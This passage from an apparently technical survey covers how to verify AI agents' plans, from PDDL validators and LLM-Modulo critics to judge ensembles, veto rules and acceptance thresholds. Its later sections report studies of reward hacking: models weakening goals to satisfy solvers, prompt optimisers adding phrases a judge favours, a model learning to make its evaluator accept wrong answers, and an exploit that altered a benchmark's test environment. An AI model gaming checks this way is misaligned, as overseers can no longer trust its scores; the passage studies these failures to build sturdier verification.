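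It is also unclear how much of the positive result comes from criticism rather than extra attempts. In Bohnet and colleagues' main test, the loop could write up to 11 plans, while the baseline wrote one. They did not test the same critic on 11 fresh plans written without feedback. Fresh attempts with a sound verifier had increased the number of block problems GPT-4 solved from 40 to 68, so a good critic might achieve much of the gain just by choosing when to stop. Huang and colleagues found that the number of attempts mattered in a related comparison. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

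All the planning results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and better planners have less to gain from revision. In the study by Stav and colleagues, self-correction on open-ended reasoning questions raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 35.3% to 47.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's only from 80.9% to 82.3%. GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans right on the Agent Planning Benchmark without revision. If it repaired and spoiled plans at the rates that fit InternVL's results, self-critique would lower that figure by about four points. A stronger model should have better rates, but a developer can measure them by comparing first and final plans on a sample of tasks with known verdicts and counting the repaired and spoiled plans separately.

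## Verification from outside the model

A model that rereads its own plan can compare it only with the task and the model's existing assumptions. External verification adds a result that does not depend on those assumptions. The table lists the main kinds, starting with the one that needs only the plan's text.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
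| Format and schema check | The plan and the rules of its format | Any broken rules | The executor can read the plan | Whether the steps make sense |
| Tool registry or live data schema | The plan, the current tools and the tables' columns | Any names that do not exist | The tools and columns that the plan names existed at that moment | Empty or wrong data |
| Formal validator | The plan and a formal description of the actions, start and goal | "Valid", or the action that fails | The plan reaches the goal if the description is true | Errors in the description |
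| Simulator or dry run | The plan and a program that imitates the tools | Predicted results | The plan works in the simulator | Differences between the simulator and the real tools |
| Limited trial | Some of the steps and a little real data | Real results | Those steps worked on that data | Other data, later changes and steps too risky to try |
| Person | The plan and the person's knowledge | Approval or objections | Nothing formal | Whatever the person overlooks or does not know |

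After the planner corrects the wrong type and the missing dependency, the supplier plan passes every format check. A schema check would find the missing arrival dates only if the plan listed the columns it needs.

A simulated database could hide the fault, because its developer may have included arrival dates out of the same habit as the planner. A trial of steps 1 and 2 on ten real deliveries would expose the fault. The trial can include step 5 only if the email goes to a test address.

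### How a formal validator works

Planning researchers usually write formal descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). As Stechly and colleagues explain, a description has three parts: the possible facts and actions, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. VAL, the validator used for several results in the previous section, takes a PDDL description and a plan and simulates the plan one action at a time.

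Here is a small description of the first two supplier steps. At the start, the only fact is *database_online*, and the goal is *late_rates*.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| fetch_deliveries | database_online | promised_dates, arrival_dates |
| calculate_rates | promised_dates, arrival_dates | late_rates |

VAL finds *database_online* among the facts, applies the first action and adds both kinds of date. The second action's preconditions now hold, so VAL applies it and adds *late_rates*. It then compares the result with the goal and accepts the plan.

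Suppose a developer rewrites the description from the delivery table's real columns, so that *fetch_deliveries* produces only *promised_dates*. The first action still works, but VAL rejects the plan because *calculate_rates* needs *arrival_dates*, which is not among the facts. According to *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005), VAL by default reports only that the plan failed. A more detailed setting names the action that failed, and an advice function lists the facts that would have to change, in this case *arrival_dates*, but not which action could supply them.

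Both verdicts on the same plan are correct. VAL's guarantee covers only the formal description, so a plan it accepts under the first description will still fail at the real table.

Howey and colleagues used VAL to help people plan operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, working from a description of nearly 70 actions. One draft plan had the lander photograph a rock and then study it with a microscope. The planning tool reported that the microscope was out of focus and that the arm was in the wrong place, and it proposed an action to fix each problem. One of the new actions had an unmet precondition. The tool was designed to leave that for the next round, so that a person could follow the repairs and reject or change them.

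The lander failed on arrival in December 2003. One proposed explanation is that the Martian atmosphere was thinner than engineers had thought. A validator has to take facts like atmospheric density from its description.

A validator also has to support every feature that the description uses. VAL can handle quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge, but only when the changes follow certain mathematical forms. It lacked some of the PDDL features needed for the workflow problems described earlier, so Kang had a planning program check those plans instead.

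### Translating a task into a formal description

Agents receive their tasks in ordinary language, so someone has to write the formal description that a validator needs. If the planner writes it, the description can contain the same assumption about arrival dates as the plan.

Some models translate well when the text is complete. In Kang's tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B turned every workflow problem into valid JSON, a structured text format, with nothing missing or invented. Three other models failed to produce valid JSON in over 90% of attempts. DeepSeek-Coder 33B reliably produced valid JSON, but on average it omitted more than six elements and invented more than six. Kang's program had generated the text from the same structured data that the models had to recover, so the text contained every necessary fact, unlike most real requests.

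Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly into PDDL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. Ambiguous wording caused some of the errors. The models had to translate only the goal, but a mistake there is serious because the validator will then accept plans for a different task.

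Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They gave models a correct description of the actions and asked them to write the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A planning program then looked for a plan, and VAL checked it. Separately, the researchers tested whether the model's problem meant the same as a reference version. The table shows the results on one set of about 60 classical problems, after up to two rounds of repair.

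| Model | Prompt | VAL accepted a plan | Problem matched the reference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No example | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | One example | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No example | 100% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One example | 100% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No example | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One example | 100% | 100% |

With GPT-4.1 mini, at least half of the plans that VAL accepted solved a different problem from the task. The newer models made almost no such errors on these problems, whose descriptions were fairly formal.

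Results were less clear for problems with durations or quantities. VAL accepted plans for at least 96% of the problems that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, but only 7% to 25% of those problems matched the reference exactly. Exact matching misses some faithful translations. On the classical problems, Claude Opus 4.7 without an example matched the reference in meaning every time, but exactly in only 77% of cases. Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for problems with durations or quantities, so the share of faithful translations there is unknown.

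They also had a model compare each generated problem with the original text. People who audited 24 of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts agreed with 13. The model had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful problems and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a weak judge cannot reliably check the translation.

### What only the database can show

The planner can discover that the table lacks arrival dates with one request for its column names, but not by rereading the supplier plan. It can then look for the dates elsewhere, perhaps in the carriers' records, or ask the user.

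Confirming the column's name does not show whether any of its entries are empty. If 5% of the arrival dates are missing, a trial on ten randomly chosen deliveries has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of the gaps. It would take 59 deliveries to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A query that counts the empty entries gives the exact number with less effort.

Agents often fail to inspect the state of the world before acting, even when inspecting it carries no risk. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* gave agents some tools that only inspected a simulated world and others that changed it. An attempt ended if the agent took an action whose precondition did not hold. The agents were allowed enough inspections to check the state before every step of a shortest plan, but they changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Most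 of the failed attempts ended because of an unmet precondition.

The best result was 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 78% when models wrote a complete plan from a full description. The agents could have fetched that description, written a plan and carried it out, so the lower score reflects how they worked rather than a harder task. The models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and current agents may look things up more often. A developer can avoid the problem by having the gate itself fetch the column names before requesting a verdict.

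Some questions need a person to answer them. For example, the managers might count a delivery as late if it misses the date first promised, or only if it misses a revised date that the customer accepted. The database may hold both dates, but only the managers can say which one they mean.

### Models that propose and critics that test

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose combining these checks in one system. It works as follows:

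1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which can also be language models, convert the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test correctness, including preconditions, timing and resources. Soft critics assess matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

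VAL or a simulator can serve as a hard critic. A language model can serve as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues do not trust it to certify that a plan is correct. Bohnet and colleagues later had success with self-critique, which weakens the claim that models cannot usefully check plans, but self-critique does not guarantee that a plan is correct.

The system's soundness comes from its hard critics. Its completeness, meaning its ability to find a plan whenever one exists, depends on what the model proposes, as *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) also notes. In early results with VAL as the critic, within 15 rounds the system solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking problems and 70% of logistics problems, but only about 10% of block-stacking problems with disguised names. VAL was equally reliable on all three, but the model rarely proposed a valid plan for the disguised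 problems.

In this design, an expert helps write the description of the actions once for each domain, and a user clarifies the request once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because repeated prompting takes too much time, and because a person who can recognise the answer may unintentionally steer the model towards it.

They also tested the design on travel planning, where requests come in ordinary language. Their critics checked limits such as the user's budget and common-sense rules such as visiting a variety of attractions. Language models helped list the critics and write their code. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate rose to about six times the earlier best of 0.7%. This rate is still very low, but the test shows that developers can build critics for parts of an informal task.

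### When a task has no verifier

The main objection to this design is that most real tasks have no sound verifier. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) points out that some questions, such as those about emotion or ethics, have no formal standard of correctness. It adds that a formal language limits which tasks a system can express, and lists time, probability and hidden information as things PDDL has trouble expressing. This somewhat overstates the limit, since extensions of PDDL cover time and probability. However, each extension needs a validator that supports it.

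*Grading the Graders* (2026) also distinguishes properties that someone can specify formally, such as a rule of syntax or arithmetic, from facts about the open world. A verifier can be complete only for the formal properties. Even when a computer checks a proof, it confirms only that the proof proves the statement, and a language model may have written the wrong statement.

Another obstacle is the work of writing a verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can replace a formal verifier, "but someone has to write that simulator too". *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write the verifier. Its system gives a coding agent a description of the evidence the verifier will see, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and principles for writing fair tests. The table compares the system with seven other coding tools, all using GLM-5.2,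 on agreement with the official verifiers. A missing verdict counts as an error.

| Tasks | Kappa, Veritas | Kappa, other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Software repair | 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
| Command-line work | 0.47 | −0.04 to 0.39 |
| Scientific command-line work | 0.55 | −0.20 to 0.47 |

The researchers developed the system on the first two sets of tasks, so the lower figures in the last two rows are a better guide to its performance on new tasks. Many of the other tools' low scores came from failing to deliver a verifier at all. The verifiers they did deliver erred mostly by rejecting correct work. All the verifiers judged completed attempts, so they would be useful after a trial run but could not judge an untested plan.

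Under one of the system's rules, which suits the supplier example well, the database overrides an agent's messages when the two disagree, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Another rule requires the verifier to mark a requirement as unchecked if none of the evidence can settle it.

Verifiers written by people also contain mistakes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe such mistakes in SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The benchmark's maintainers drew 500 tasks from those that passed the review, yet a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. In another case, an exploit scored 100% without solving any task, because the official verifier accepted test results from an environment that the agent could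 alter.

Researchers can also train a verifier where no formal rule exists. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes one that scores every step, every link and the plan as a whole, so that the planner can locate likely faults. These scores are independent of the planner's own assessment, but they are still predictions, and a trained verifier can miss a fault that its training examples did not contain.

Given this objection, developers can't guarantee most plans as a whole, but they can still verify parts of them. For example, a program can prove that the supplier plan has no cycle, even though nothing can prove that the managers will find the comparison useful.

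### Verified results as training data

A verifier's results can also improve the planner. *Governance Records as Supervision* used VAL to select training data for Qwen3-14B. The model reasoned at length about 32 problems that required replanning after blocks had moved, with up to eight attempts at each. VAL accepted a plan for 24 of them. The researcher then trained the same model on those 24 plans so that it could answer without lengthy reasoning.

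Before training, the model solved 1 of 80 new problems without reasoning and 30 with reasoning. After training, it solved 57 without reasoning, and answered about 56 times as fast as the untrained model did with reasoning. Models from eight further training runs on the same 24 plans, each with different random settings, solved 45 to 70 of the problems. All the problems involved only five or six blocks, so the result shows that a model can learn a narrow skill from very few verified plans.

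It is less clear that the verification of each plan made the difference. The study compared three ways of choosing one plan for each of the 24 problems:

| Plans chosen by | Valid plans among the 24 | Problems solved, average of eight training runs |
|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 | 39.0% |
| The model itself | 20 | 35.8% |
| Correct format only | 15 | 27.3% |

VAL's selection did clearly better than the model's in two of the eight runs and clearly worse in one, with no clear difference in the other five. The comparison was narrow because each problem had only one valid candidate, so the training sets chosen by VAL and by the model shared 20 of their 24 plans. All three sets also left out the eight problems for which VAL had accepted nothing, so the study does not measure what would happen if VAL were not used at any stage.

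Training a model to pass a verifier can also teach it to pass without doing the task. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write complete PDDL descriptions, including the actions and the goal. When the only reward was for descriptions that a planning program could solve, the model produced solvable descriptions for 39.8% of tasks, but descriptions that were both solvable and faithful to the task for only 25.6%. More than a third of the solvable descriptions therefore misrepresented the task. The most common fault was a weakened goal. In the supplier task, a model could replace "the managers have a correct comparison" with "the managers have an email", and a plan to send a blank message would pass.

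Their full method also trained the model to score its descriptions and repair the ones that failed. This raised the share of solvable descriptions to 70.8% and of faithful ones to 66.3%. The scoring part learned only from the planning program's results, so its benefit to faithfulness is somewhat surprising. Tests on other kinds of task would show whether the effect is general.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combined execution results with a rubric. A planner model wrote its reasoning about a coding or mathematics problem, and a second model, which did not change during training, used that reasoning to produce the answer. The planner's reward was:

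reward = 0.5*V* + 0.5*Q*(*p* − *p*₀)

Here *V* is the verifier's result for the answer, *Q* is the rubric score from 0 to 1, *p* is the second model's success rate with the reasoning, and *p*₀ is its success rate without it. With a rubric score of 0.9, the second term adds 0.09 if the reasoning raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and subtracts 0.09 if the reasoning lowers it to 20%. If the reasoning does not change the success rate, the second term is zero even when the rubric score is high.

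On coding problems, this reward produced better results than training on the verifier's result alone:

| Model | Before training | Verifier's result only | With rubric and measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 65.9% | 68.3% |

The gains over the verifier alone are between 2.0 and 2.6 points. This comparison adds the rubric and the measured benefit at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed. A developer could use the same measurement without training by running an executor with and without a sample of plans and testing whether the plans with higher rubric scores help more.

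### Who should settle each criterion

A criterion needs outside evidence if its answer could change while the task and the plan's text stay the same. Otherwise, a checker should evaluate it if a fixed rule is enough, and a model should judge it if not. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this division. It found that models verify logical and mathematical work more easily than answers that depend on recalling facts, and that they tend to accept solutions that resemble their own.

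| Criterion | Who or what should settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every dependency points to an existing step, and there is no cycle | Checker | A fixed rule gives a certain answer |
| Every type is on the allowed list | Checker | The program only has to look up the label |
| Inputs and outputs fit the step's type | Checker, if the plan declares them | A program can compare the declared forms |
| Each step declares every step whose output it uses | Checker for named inputs, model for free text | The planner may have left an input out of its declaration |
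| No step destroys something that a later step needs | Checker if the plan lists effects, otherwise a model | Most agents' plans do not list what a step destroys |
| Each type suits the work described | Model, with a description of each data source | The answer depends on what the instruction means |
| The plan does not contradict itself or the task | Model, with a checker for numerical limits | Two statements can conflict without breaking a format rule |
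| Every step contributes to the result | Model | A checker can only flag output that no other step uses |
| The steps would reach the goal if each succeeded | Model, or a formal validator if a trusted description exists | Few tasks come with a formal description |
| The tools and columns exist | Outside evidence: the registry or live schema | They can change while the plan stays the same |
| The data are present and complete | Outside evidence: a query or limited trial | Column names do not reveal empty entries |
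| The agent has the access it needs | Outside evidence: a harmless trial call | A tool's description may omit a login requirement |
| Steps with outside effects require approval | Checker, using the developer's own list of tools | The planner's label may be wrong |
| The plan interprets the request correctly | The person who made the request | The wording may allow several readings |

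## Combining the verdicts into a decision

The gate has to combine the verdicts from checkers, judges and outside tests into a single decision. Suppose a rubric scores each dimension from 1 to 5, and a plan gets 5 for coherence, 5 for types and 1 for dependencies because two of its steps depend on each other. Neither step can start, but the average score is 3.67, so a gate with a threshold of 3.5 accepts the plan.

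### Averages, minimums and vetoes

A gate can avoid this mistake by requiring a minimum score on every dimension. It can also use a veto, sending back any plan with a listed fatal fault and averaging the scores only if there is none. The table shows how the rules apply to three plans.

| Coherence, types, dependencies | Plan | Average of at least 3.5 | At least 3 on every dimension | Veto, then average of at least 3.5 |
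|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | Two steps wait for each other | Accept | Revise | Revise |
| 5, 2, 5 | One type is a poor choice, but its worker can do the job | Accept | Revise | Accept |
| 3, 3, 3 | Mediocre throughout, with no fatal fault | Revise | Accept | Revise |

Only the veto rule distinguishes the fatal fault from the harmless one and still rejects the mediocre plan. It requires the developer to decide in advance which faults are fatal.

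A larger weight for dependencies can't replace a veto, because a weight that is large enough can become too small when the developer adds a dimension. In the toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch, the standard score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights. With three dimensions, a weight of just over 1.2 for dependencies would bring the first plan below 3.5. With seven dimensions and a 5 on the other six, the weight would have to exceed 3.6.

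Several benchmarks score finished work with a veto. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking tasks, uses this formula for tasks with a single exchange:

score = *G* × (sum of the weights of the criteria that passed) / (sum of all the weights)

*G* is 1 if every mandatory criterion passes and 0 otherwise. A criterion fails if a program's check tied to it fails, regardless of the judge's verdict. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a machining task in which the part's shape earns points only if the simulated tool avoids collisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also sets the score to zero if the work only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria.

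*PPT-Eval* (2026) objects that a rule of this kind often gives no credit for partial progress. That matters more when researchers use the score to compare or train agents than when a gate uses it to accept or reject a plan, as long as the gate reports to the planner which veto applied. The gate would send the plan back even if the rule gave partial credit.

Requiring every check to pass also means that adding checks can reject more sound plans. If each check passes 95% of sound plans and their errors are independent, three checks pass 86% of sound plans (0.95³) and seven pass 70% (0.95⁷). If all seven always reject the same sound plans, 95% still pass. The real figure usually lies between these, and a developer can measure it on plans known to be sound. A test for cycles can safely have a veto because it never rejects a plan without one, but giving a veto to a judge's opinion about whether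 the steps make sense is riskier.

### The gate on 100 plans

Suppose a planner writes 100 plans, 40 of them sound, then checks them itself and passes 90% of the sound plans and 50% of the faulty ones. The 50% is an assumption, but in coding tests by Pombal and colleagues, models passed between 6% and 79% of their own failures. The table also shows what happens if a checker first removes 60% of the faulty plans and none of the sound ones.

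| | Sound | Faulty | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans written | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Accepted by the self-check alone | 36 | 30 | 66 | 45% |
| Accepted by the checker and the self-check | 36 | 12 | 48 | 25% |

If *s* is the share of plans that are sound, *t* the share of sound plans that the judge passes and *f* the share of faulty plans that it passes, then:

faulty share of accepted plans = (1 − *s*)*f* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

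If a checker lets through a share *c* of the faulty plans, *cf* replaces *f*. Here *c* is 0.4, so *cf* is 0.2.

The result depends on the planner as well as the judge. If 80 of the 100 plans were sound, the same self-check without a checker would accept 82 plans, and only 12% of them would be faulty.

Multiplying *c* by *f* assumes independence, meaning that the judge passes half of the faulty plans that get past the checker, just as it passes half of all faulty plans. In the worst case, it passes all 24. The gate then accepts 60 plans, 40% of them faulty, and the checker has hardly helped. In the best case, the judge rejects all 24, and every accepted plan is sound.

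A format checker and the judge are both likely to miss faults like the supplier plan's missing arrival dates, which pushes the result towards the worst case. The checker helps most when it catches faults that the judge tends to miss.

Adding judges raises the same problem. If three judges with these pass rates made independent mistakes and all had to approve, they would accept about 37 plans, 20% of them faulty. If they always agreed, they would do no better than one judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

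effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors.

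More votes can make a gate worse. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the accepted answers became slightly less reliable overall. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On difficult science questions, however, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A developer needs labelled examples to find out which case applies.

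### Trying again after a rejection

A system can respond to a rejection by having the planner write a new plan from the original task, and repeat this until the judge approves one. For tasks of equal difficulty and independent attempts, Iyengar gives the chance of ending with a sound accepted plan after up to *N* attempts:

chance = (*a* / *q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that a single plan is both sound and accepted, and *q* is the chance that it is accepted at all. The first factor is the share of accepted plans that are sound, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything. Only the second depends on the number of attempts. With the self-check above, *a* is 0.36 and *q* is 0.66, which gives these results for 100 tasks:

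| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 36 | 30 | 45% |
| 2 | 88 | 48 | 40 | 45% |
| 3 | 96 | 52 | 44 | 45% |
| No limit | 100 | 55 | 45 | 45% |

Retrying therefore produces more sound plans and more faulty ones in the same proportion. It is worthwhile only if the benefit of the extra sound plans outweighs the harm from the extra faulty ones.

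In practice, the faulty share usually rises with more attempts because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the planner's plans are sound 70% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average is still 40%, and the faulty share after one attempt is still 45%, but it rises to 50% with a limit of three attempts and 51% with no limit. The judge rejects more plans for the hard tasks, so most retries go to tasks where the planner rarely succeeds. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code that had to pass imperfect tests. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed, further attempts soon brought little benefit and eventually did harm.

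Retrying also doesn't help when the gate accepts a faulty plan. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026), two small models wrote programs for 72 tasks. A separate program ran a few public tests on each answer and allowed one retry if the answer failed. Hidden tests determined the final grade. For one model, Ornith 1.5 9B, the published counts imply that 54 first answers passed the public tests and that 17 of those were wrong. Even if every retry had succeeded, the model would have solved only 76.4% of the tasks.

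A fresh attempt raised Ornith's success rate from 51.4% to 59.7%, while repairing the rejected program raised it to 52.8%. For the other model, Gemma 4 E4B, repair did slightly better than a fresh attempt, with 63.9% against 62.5%. None of the differences Rykhtik tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of retry is better.

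A faulty verifier can also make retrying pointless. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verifier programs written by language models. Between 88% and 96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. A system with such a verifier would retry until it reached its limit and then discard good work. If the gate rejects several different plans for one task, a person should check the gate as well as the plans.

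### Learning to please the judge

The share in the table above stays constant only if each new plan is independent of the earlier verdicts. If the planner receives the judge's objections, it can fix the faults or just reword the plan until the judge accepts it.

In the example, the self-check rejects 34 of the 100 plans. Suppose the planner revises them and the judge approves 30. If 20 of those are sound, the faulty share of all accepted plans falls from 45% to 42%. If only ten are sound, it rises to 52%. Revision raises the faulty share whenever more than 45% of the newly approved plans are faulty. The judge's scores can't show whether this is the case.

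*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this problem with one model that wrote, scored and revised essays. Its scores diverged from those of people who had received the same scoring instructions. Wahi (2026) describes a more recent case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which covers systems that automatically rewrite an agent's prompt to raise its score. In a task about contract clauses, the system made the agent begin every explanation with set phrases that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more accurate at finding defects.

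The strongest evidence comes from training, where a model changes in response to thousands of scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share was lower, between 15% and 28%, and did not trend upwards.

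The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A rubric for plans can avoid this by splitting "Every step has the right type and declares its dependencies" into two criteria.

The aggregation rule can also lead a model to raise its score without improving its answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of medical criteria as the reward. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, the researchers had tested the reward by editing some answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The trained model wrote long answers in which the main decision was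 often hard to find.

The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the doctors' criteria rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Another variant, in which the judge read the whole list and gave one score, reached 36.7, so grouping is not the only remedy. All of these scores were still well below the untrained model's.

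These two studies suggest that a gate should use narrow questions but require a plan to pass every question in a group, so that easy points can't offset a serious fault. Neither study tested that combination on plans.

A few rounds of revision optimize against the judge much less than training does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a model revised 40 items over six rounds, using a judge's feedback. The improvement remained when the same judge scored the items afresh. Judges from another model family rated these revisions 0.06 standard deviations higher than revisions made without the feedback, with a margin of error that includes zero. The researchers found no moderate or large effect of tailoring to one judge, but they could not rule out a small one. A short loop may therefore be fairly safe, while a system that keeps rewriting its planning prompt to raise its scores is at greater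 risk of tailoring its plans to the judge.

To detect the problem, a developer can have a stronger judge from another family score the same plans at intervals. If the first judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the planner has probably learned to raise the first judge's scores without improving its plans. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this pattern, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. Giving the evaluator some correct answers can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator answer "yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

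Checkers are less vulnerable to this pressure because rewording a plan does not change whether it contains a cycle. In Wahi's system, a rejection by a mechanical check therefore overrides a judge's approval, never the reverse. But a program can also reward the wrong thing. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, and the program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for each. Those 3s were closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores, so the system chose the empty rubric as the best version.

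### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer needs plans already labelled as sound or faulty, either by human judgement or from trial runs, and an estimate of how much worse a false accept is than a false reject. This invented example uses 100 labelled plans, 40 of them sound. The last three columns give the total penalty when a false reject counts as 1 and a false accept counts as 1, 5 or 20.

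| Accept if the score is at least | False accepts | False rejects | Cost at 1 | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 202 | 802 |
| 3.5 | 30 | 4 | 34 | 154 | 604 |
| 4.0 | 12 | 8 | **20** | 68 | 248 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 18 | 21 | **33** | 78 |
| Accept nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

When a false accept and a false reject are equally bad, the best threshold is 4.0. When a false accept is five times as bad, 4.5 is better. When it is 20 times as bad, the best choice is to accept no plan based on the judge's score alone, so the developer needs a better check or a person's approval.

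The same rule applies to a single plan. If a false accept is *r* times as bad as a false reject, accepting is better only when the chance that the plan is faulty is below 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 20, that is just under 5%.

At a threshold of 4.5, the judge passed 3 of 60 faulty plans, or 5%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The developer also chose the threshold that looked best on these plans, so it will probably do a little worse on new ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that allows for sampling error. The judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a limit, which the developer sets using labelled examples so that the error rate among the verdicts stays below a chosen level with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the labelled ones.

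The best threshold also depends on what happens after a rejection. Iyengar examined a software-repair agent in which a language model rated each repair and rejected any it scored below 0.5. When the agent had only one attempt, this filter lowered the share of problems it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and nothing replaced them. A strict threshold became useful only with four or more attempts. This calculation counts a wrong repair as no worse than no repair, so it would not suit a plan that sends emails, where a wrong action can be worse than none.

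A new version of the judge needs a new test, because its severity may have changed. Severity can cause many errors at a pass mark. In Sunkavalli's study, the most severe of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays when the pass mark was 600 out of 1,000. After a correction based on 100 essays with human scores, it still misclassified about a quarter, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions alone.

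*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that testing a new judge requires no new labels, because the developer can reuse the existing examples.

A new planner's plans need new labels, because their faults may be harder to spot. In Iyengar's data, a fixed set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old, weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Pass rates measured on an old planner's plans may make a gate look much safer than it is.

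Between tests, a change in the approval rate is a rough warning that the plans or the judge's error rates have changed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect work from a small labelled set and uses them to correct its verdicts on a larger one. In the symbols used above, the judge approves a share *f* + (*t* − *f*)*s* of all plans. For the self-check, that is 0.5 + 0.4*s*, or 66% when 40% of the plans are sound. If approvals rise to 82%, the formula implies 80% of plans are now sound. But approvals would also rise if the planner had learned to get more unsound plans past the judge, so only a fresh set of labels can confirm the improvement.

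### Whether the agent follows the approved plan

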